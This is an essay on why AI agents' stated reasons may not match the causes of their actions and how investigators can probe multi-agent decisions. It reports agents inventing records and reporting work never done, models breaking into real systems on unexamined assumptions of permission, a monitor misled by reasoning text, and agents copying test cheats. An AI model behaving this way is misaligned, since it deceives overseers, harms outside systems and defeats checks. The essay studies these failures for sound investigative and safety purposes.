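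Cheah and colleagues tried to train models to give more faithful explanations. They took two open models with about eight billion parameters each, inserted words or phrases into questions, and recorded whether each insertion changed the model's answer. During training, they rewarded the model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not. The correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it started near zero and rose to as much as 0.664. It reached 0.691 on one set of questions of a kind the models had not trained on.

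The researchers also tried a simpler method, training the models only to answer yes or no to whether an insertion had influenced them. The models learned to do this about equally well, but still left the influences out of their explanations. A model can therefore have the information an explanation needs and not use it.

The skill was fairly narrow. The researchers used two kinds of insertion, random words and phrases expressing a user's opinion, and a model trained on one kind usually improved little on the other. They also checked whether the models were using a trick, such as copying out most of the question to be sure of mentioning the right word, and concluded that they were not. The models may still have learned to recognize what an inserted word looks like, which would work in these tests but be of little use to the purchasing clerk, whose request contains no planted words.

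### Reporting an internal state

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model has no access to the processes that generate its output, so genuine introspection is unlikely. Recent experiments suggest that this claim is too strong. In his main test, Lindsey added the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's internal activity while it processed a question about whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time, before writing anything from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually failed.

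Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, made the task easier to score. They kept the text the same, added a pattern at one of ten marked places or at none, and asked three small open models to say where it was. On average, the models found the right place in 44 to 66 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The researchers had selected concepts that worked well, which inflates these figures, and the models sometimes reported changes that had not happened. In the worst case, Llama with one set of shuffled labels reported a change in 87 percent of the trials in which nothing had been added.

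The models may also be detecting something quite crude. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), apparent introspection may only be noticing that something is abnormal, since models cannot reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a change to their input. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could detect a disturbance but not reliably identify its content. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), researchers added a concept to the internal activity of models that process both images and text, and the models often reported that it was visible in the picture.

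A model's internal state can also affect its behaviour without showing up in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added patterns associated with pain to models. The patterns changed what the models did and were still detectable where the models formed their answers. The researchers could also train a model to name the state without error. But when simply asked, the models reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in control runs. A cause like this would be missing from any explanation the model gave, even though no one had concealed it.

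A report can also change while the situation does not. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models an impossible data-entry task in which the software rejected every attempt with a new demand. At each step the model had to rate its own strain from 1 to 7. One tool was described as resetting the model's "internal processing state" but did nothing for the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect in every model. Szeider allows that the ratings might be accurate reports of an internal state that the wording had changed. Even then, a lower rating would not be evidence that the task was going better.

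Anthropic researchers led by Wes Gurnee have since described a part of a Claude model's internal activity, in its middle layers, whose contents the model can report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare it to the workspace that they think makes information available for report in the human brain. If the finding holds up, it may help explain why a model can name some of its internal states but wrongly describes how it does arithmetic.

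### How far the parallel with Weick goes

Weick's maxim about seeing what one says describes Shkolnikov's guessing game almost literally. The model produced a number, which became part of the text it read, and from then on the model treated the number as its choice and could explain it. The maxim fits well when a model answers first and is asked for its reason later. It fits less well when the answer depends on reasoning text the model has already written, as it would for a board that had considered a paper before voting.

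Weick also expected people to defend a choice more firmly when it was public, irrevocable and their own. Models do not seem to behave like this in conversation. Wu correctly told thirteen models which reply they had preferred, then pressed them to change their minds, and the median model gave way 91 percent of the time. But these choices were easy to take back, so a fairer comparison would test models after an action they could not easily undo, such as spending someone's money.

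The largest difference is that an investigator can rerun a model's decision but not an organization's. Nobody can reopen the depot with lower running costs to see whether it closes again. The clerk's auditor can give the same model the same request a thousand times, then another thousand times with the suppliers in reverse order. If the recommendation changes with the order, the position of the name was a cause, regardless of the model's explanation. This test requires the exact text of the request and access to the same version of the model. It shows what the model tends to do, so the auditor still has to infer what happened in the original case.

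Researchers can also examine a model's internal computation, but so far this has been slow. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the activity behind a request of tens of words, and their method captured only a fraction of the computation. Zou and colleagues went further with their small models. They found a group of 32 components that controls whether the model reports a change, and one or two others that help determine which place it names. When they switched off the effect of the larger group, the model stopped reporting changes even though the information about the place was still available. This is more direct evidence than anyone has about a chief executive, but it explains only a choice among eleven permitted answers.

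## What could be found behind the decisions of an organization run by AI?

An investigator who has the exact text a model received can rerun its decision. An organization of many agents is harder to examine, because agents act on what other agents write, and the cause of a result may not lie in any single session. The closest real examples of such organizations so far are small experimental businesses, security tests that went wrong, and teams of agents in laboratories.

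### A meeting that never took place

For about a month in the spring of 2025, a Claude model ran a shop that Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's office. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so it kept notes to refer to later.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that on 31 March an AI agent referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the Simpsons, to sign the contract. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything, and the agent tried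 to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

The agent then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. In its notes, it described a meeting where it learned from Anthropic security that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a real person. No such meeting took place. The agent gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop.

The explanation is a rationalization that the agent built on a single cue, the date. But the agent also wrote the invented meeting into its notes, with the right date, before it explained itself to anyone. An investigator who had only the notes would have taken them for a contemporaneous record that confirmed the agent's story, and would have had to ask the security team to discover the error. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. The invented explanation may have ended it, or something else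 may have. Rerunning the morning with the note deleted might have helped to show which.

The notes and messages could also mislead by recording plans that the agent soon dropped. When an employee questioned a 25 percent staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was on the staff, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. An investigator who found the announcement might conclude that the shop had changed its policy.

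HurumoAI, Evan Ratliff's start-up, had the same trouble with several agents. According to R&D World, an agent called Ash reported in detail that mobile performance was up 40 percent when nobody had done any development work. Another agent, Megan, dismissed the human intern by voicemail and then contacted her on Slack as if she still worked there.

Someone who later asked why HurumoAI had dismissed its intern would find a voicemail suggesting that there had been a decision and Slack messages suggesting that there had been none, both of them genuine records. In a firm like this, a false report of work looks just like a true one because both are messages. Investigators can check such a report against logs that software keeps automatically and the agents do not write. If Ash's report had been true, for example, the list of changes to the program would have shown the work.

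Later models make fewer such blunders, but they can still argue themselves into bad conduct. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reported on a second phase of the shop in December 2025. In 2026 Anthropic mentioned that Claude Fable 5 had rationalized price-fixing in a business test, which it had earlier called unethical. If a regulator had asked that model for its reasons, it would probably have given a respectable argument.

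### How Anthropic investigated its own models

The price-fixing example comes from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each incident involved a single agent working alone, so none is an example of an organization run by AI. But the assessment is an unusually detailed attempt to find out why an agent acted as it did.

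In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' reasoning text, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

By then, its researchers had added three methods besides reading the reasoning text. They cut a transcript off partway through, inserted a question and read the model's reply. They edited the evidence in a transcript and reran the model from that point. They also examined the model's internal activity, though they considered those results only weakly suggestive.

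For the most serious incident, the researchers showed fresh copies of the same model each piece of evidence separately. The copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning text for only 1 percent. The model could recognize the evidence but almost never did so while working on its task.

The reruns tested whether the model's stated belief affected what it did. When signs of a real system were made clearer at one point in the transcript, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. When a line in the transcript stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated one instead. The belief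 therefore changed the model's actions only when the evidence was explicit.

The model's own earlier activity seems to have been another cause. The researchers inserted a reminder that the model must not touch systems outside its task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. An investigator would not have learned this from the model's reasoning text, which was about whether the internet was real.

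In another incident, a different model did know that its target was a real company. When asked whether it had permission, it said yes in 75 percent of samples. When asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had none. Yet permission strongly affected whether it acted. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it acted, at 67 percent instead of 69, while a notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23 percent. The model had acted on an assumption of permission that it almost never examined. In the terms used for people and departments, that assumption was an operative cause but not a prior reason.

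In the third incident, the model stopped when it recognized the name of a real company and declared the company out of bounds. When the researchers reran the transcript from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases, and with an invented company name it never stopped. Recognizing the company therefore helped to produce the decision to stop, but it was rarely enough, and the original outcome was partly luck. A single record of a decision by a model or a board could not show this.

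The researchers' questions also affected the answers. The first model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time. These answers contradict one another, so they cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed.

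Stated reasons can also mislead an automated investigator. Anthropic ran one of its Claude-based monitors over the transcript of the first incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

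Anthropic still says it trusts reasoning text and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Its caution about reruns is reasonable, since another Claude model had to simulate the outside systems and may have done it badly. But in these incidents, the mistaken account in July came from reading what the models had written, and the reruns did much to correct it.

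### Which agent, and which step?

When several agents work together, an investigator has to find the relevant agent before asking about its reasons. Researchers call this *failure attribution*, which means using the log of a failed run to identify the agent that caused the failure and the step at which it did so. Most of them give the log to a language model and ask it to identify both.

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method in a 2025 study of 127 multi-agent systems identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5 percent of cases and the step responsible in 14.2 percent. Two studies from October 2026 show how far this has improved. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues asked leading models directly which agent and step were responsible. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for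 Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues built a method that traces how an error passes from one step to the next. Both studies used logs from the same benchmark, though apparently not the same selection.

| Method | Long logs: right agent | Long logs: right step | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
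| Claude Opus 5, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 68% | 36% | 65% | 52% |
| Tracing method (Liao and colleagues) | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

An investigator using these methods would usually find the right agent but would look at the wrong step about half the time on short logs and about two-thirds of the time on long ones. Judging from its percentages, the study by Zheng and colleagues seems to have used only about 28 long logs, so one log would move a score by more than three points. The longest logs in the benchmark have 130 steps, while the agents in Anthropic's incidents took up to about 2,000 actions.

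Zheng and colleagues also studied the internal activity of seven small open models. A simple program trained on that activity identified the failing step much more often than the models did when asked. One model named it in 24 percent of short logs at best, while the program found it in 37 percent. If larger models are similar, the model that reads a log may contain some information that an investigator wants but that does not appear in its answer.

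The scores also depend on what counts as the right answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which three people with experience of such systems read each log and discuss it until they all agree. Liao and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a step is decisive if correcting it would have rescued the run. When several steps meet this test, they follow the convention of choosing the earliest.

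At the depot, for example, a longer lease, an exception to the hiring freeze or a little more patience in the logistics department might each have kept the site open. Under the convention, the property department caused the closure because its step came first. Everyone who applies the convention gets the same answer, but nothing in the depot's history justifies choosing that step over the other two.

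Langley and colleagues argued that observers often supply the "decision" after the event. Observers of an organization run by AI can similarly decide afterward which agent was responsible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore keeps the annotators' disagreements in its benchmark as useful information. Observers may choose which of three steps to call the cause, but their choice does not affect whether the depot would have stayed open with a longer lease.

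*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids human labels by testing each diagnosis. A model reads the log of a failed run and proposes one different action at one step. The researchers restore the exact state before that step, substitute the new action and let the original agent carry on. They also restore the state and repeat the agent's original action, because a second attempt may succeed by luck. The diagnosis gets credit only for its improvement over repeating the original action.

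One study used 62 failures in a simulated back office where agents handled refunds, recalls and stock. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and no model could repair five of the failures. Older benchmarks were easier to exploit because on some of them just naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time.

Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can work even if it isn't made where the trouble began. They also had models watch runs in progress and step in once if they saw a mistake coming. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best at explaining failures afterwards, was the worst of five at preventing them. A convincing explanation of last year's closure is therefore weak evidence that the agent giving it would have seen the closure coming.

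### A cause in the shared record

In all these tests, something had visibly gone wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) instead examined a case in which agents broke a rule to get their work past its check. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test.

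Seven percent of the agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence did not encourage cheating, and its author presumably meant only to explain the procedure.

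Once the shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. To find out how much the label mattered, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the words around it. In one experiment, agents copied the cheat 96 percent of the time when it was marked "accepted" and 68 percent of the time when a line was added about an audit reversing the acceptance. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who saw one still cheated.

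The agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning text, so reading it would have helped an investigator find this influence. But Vaid considers the label experiments better evidence, because reasoning text can omit causes. In those experiments, reversing the acceptance did not end the copying, so it was not the whole cause. The record also showed agents how to pass a test that honest code could not pass, which probably explains much of the remaining copying.

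Other causes are less likely to turn up in any agent's reasons. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test, and saw no cheating, cheated 14 percent of the time, while agents with an empty record never cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of only six neighbours, one agent that always cheated was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, the share of cheating had risen from 11 to 30 percent. Any of these agents could have mentioned a neighbour's code, but none could have known that a single cheater had started it. An investigator could establish that only by comparing networks or following the code from neighbour to neighbour.

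The record did not affect every model this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The cause was therefore the combination of the label and the kind of model that read it, so an inquiry that named only one would have been incomplete.

In real incidents, nobody has varied the record to test its effect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 case in which agents found notes about cheating that other agents had left on a message board. They would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The notes may have mattered partly because they helped justify what the agents were already doing. If so, the agents found this reason after they had begun to act, and a log showing that they read the notes and then cheated would be misleading about the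 order.

### The depot, run by agents

Suppose three AI agents replace the depot firm's three departments, a fourth plans its sites, and a fifth writes reports for the board. A year after the closure, the reporting agent gives the board the familiar explanation about cutting costs. The rest of this example is inference from the studies above.

An inquiry might find any of four things:

- **A weighed reason that drove the closure.** In January the planning agent compared the costs of all the sites, concluded that the depot should go, and told the other agents to let the lease lapse and stop hiring.
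- **A weighed reason that made no difference.** The planning agent reached the same conclusion and put it in a shared folder. The other agents closed the depot by following their own rules.
- **A cause that no agent weighed.** The property agent let the lease lapse because the shared record listed several lapsed leases as "completed", and it did the same with this one.
- **Many small acts and no overall reason.** The property, hiring and routing agents each followed their own rules, as the three departments did in the original story.

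| Finding | Messages and logs | Reruns | Interviews with the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed, and drove the act | A cost comparison dated before the first step, and instructions that follow from it | With lower costs in the comparison, the depot stays open | The planning agent can point to its comparison |
| Weighed, without effect | The same comparison, but no sign that another agent opened it | With the comparison deleted, the depot still closes | The planning agent may claim the closure as its own |
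| Not weighed | Ordinary entries, with nothing about the label | With the label changed, the property agent renews the lease | The property agent may offer a sensible reason that played no part |
| Small acts combined | A reason for each step, and no mention of closing the depot | Changing any one step may keep the depot open | Each agent can explain its own step, and may invent a reason for the whole |

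AI agents offer the clearest advantage on the second finding. In the original version of the story, nobody could be sure that a manager had never glanced at the analyst's memo, but software can record every time an agent opens a file. It is harder to tell whether the memo influenced an agent that opened it and quoted it in its reasoning text. If the agent would have done the same thing without the memo, its log would look exactly like that of an agent the memo had influenced, and only reruns could distinguish them.

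With complete logs, an investigator could also establish that something was absent. If no message, file or reasoning text mentions closing the depot before October, the investigator can say with some confidence that no agent considered it. With human managers, an investigator could not rule out an unrecorded telephone call. But the search has to be complete. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts with the help of an AI agent, and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million. Even a complete search covers only what agents wrote, and they may act on something they never put into words.

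Rerunning a whole organization is much harder than rerunning one model. The investigator has to restore every agent and the firm's files, and also reproduce the behaviour of the landlord and customers, who will not repeat it on request. The chance of a different outcome also grows with each step. If each of three agents takes its step in 80 percent of reruns, independently of the others, the depot closes in 51 percent. The investigator would therefore learn very little from one rerun in which it stays open.

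Even a restored computer system may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and restored it several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the simulated tools failed 5 percent of the time, and at 20 when the tools failed 20 percent of the time. An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have wrongly trusted them. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

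Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should attribute an agent's behaviour to something in its history without changing that part of the history and running the agent again. They point out that someone reading a finished log cannot tell a cause from something that occurred alongside it. Their standard is right for the first three findings, but the fourth could pass every such test and still mislead. Reruns might show that the depot would have stayed open if the property agent had been able to sign for ten years, which identifies a cause of the closure but not a reason for it.

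An observer who says that the firm closed the depot attributes to the firm an act that none of its agents performed. This is sensible for some purposes, because the workers need somebody to hold responsible. But it doesn't answer the board member's question about why the firm closed the depot. A truthful report would list the steps that led to the closure and include the fact that no agent had considered their combined result.

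Interviews are useful for all four findings if the investigator asks carefully. The question "Why did you close the depot?" implies that the agent closed it. Asking the hiring agent why it stopped recruiting in May assumes much less. An investigator can also rerun an agent from the moment before each step and ask the question hundreds of times, in several wordings, because each rerun starts with no memory of the previous interview. If the answers change with the wording, as they did in Anthropic's incidents, the investigator at least learns to give them little weight.

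### Notes that become reasons

Agents that work for months have to rely on notes and summaries. If a reporting agent writes in a shared file that a depot was "closed to cut costs", a planning agent may read this the following spring and propose closing two more depots for the same reason. This would be a written form of what Weick calls retention.

There is some evidence that agents' notes can work this way. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, in which one agent discovered a way to get false mathematical proofs accepted. The agent saved the discovery in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs, so that label became part of what it would know next time. The platform automatically put every accepted proof into a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found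 the false ones.

The effect does not always occur. Vaid gave agents a second problem after they had seen an accepted cheat on the first. Within the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so the notes passed on little of the effect. The DeepMind case differs in several ways, and one obvious difference is that its agent had deliberately recorded its shortcut as worth keeping.

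A summary can also change what an agent says about its own past. During long sessions, software replaces the earlier text with a summary so that the model can continue. In the most serious of the incidents that Anthropic examined, the model's readiness to admit possible harm fell almost to zero after the first summary and jumped to about 40 percent after the second, though the evidence about the outside world had not suddenly changed. Investigators who questioned the agent just before the second summary would have reported a very different state of mind from those who questioned it just after.

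Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe experiments that come close to testing retention directly. In one, researchers replaced a model's memory of earlier rounds in a repeated game, where players can cooperate or betray each other, with invented cooperative rounds. One model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent. In another, researchers took a wrong statement from a model's reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Models then pointed out the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A false reason may therefore do more damage in an agent's current reasoning than after it is stored in a labeled file.

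Unlike the human memories Weick had in mind, a file does not fade, so a mistaken sentence about the depot could keep its original wording for years. The shop's discounts suggest that agents do neglect their notes, but it is unknown whether they neglect false notes more than true ones.

The investigator could question the property agent without the influence of the official explanation, which may not be possible with people such as the Australian fire officer, who may have absorbed it. The firm could give the agent its files as they stood in March, without the sentence about costs, and ask why it is letting the lease lapse. This would work only if the firm had kept the old files and the old model, and the answer would still need checking against reruns.
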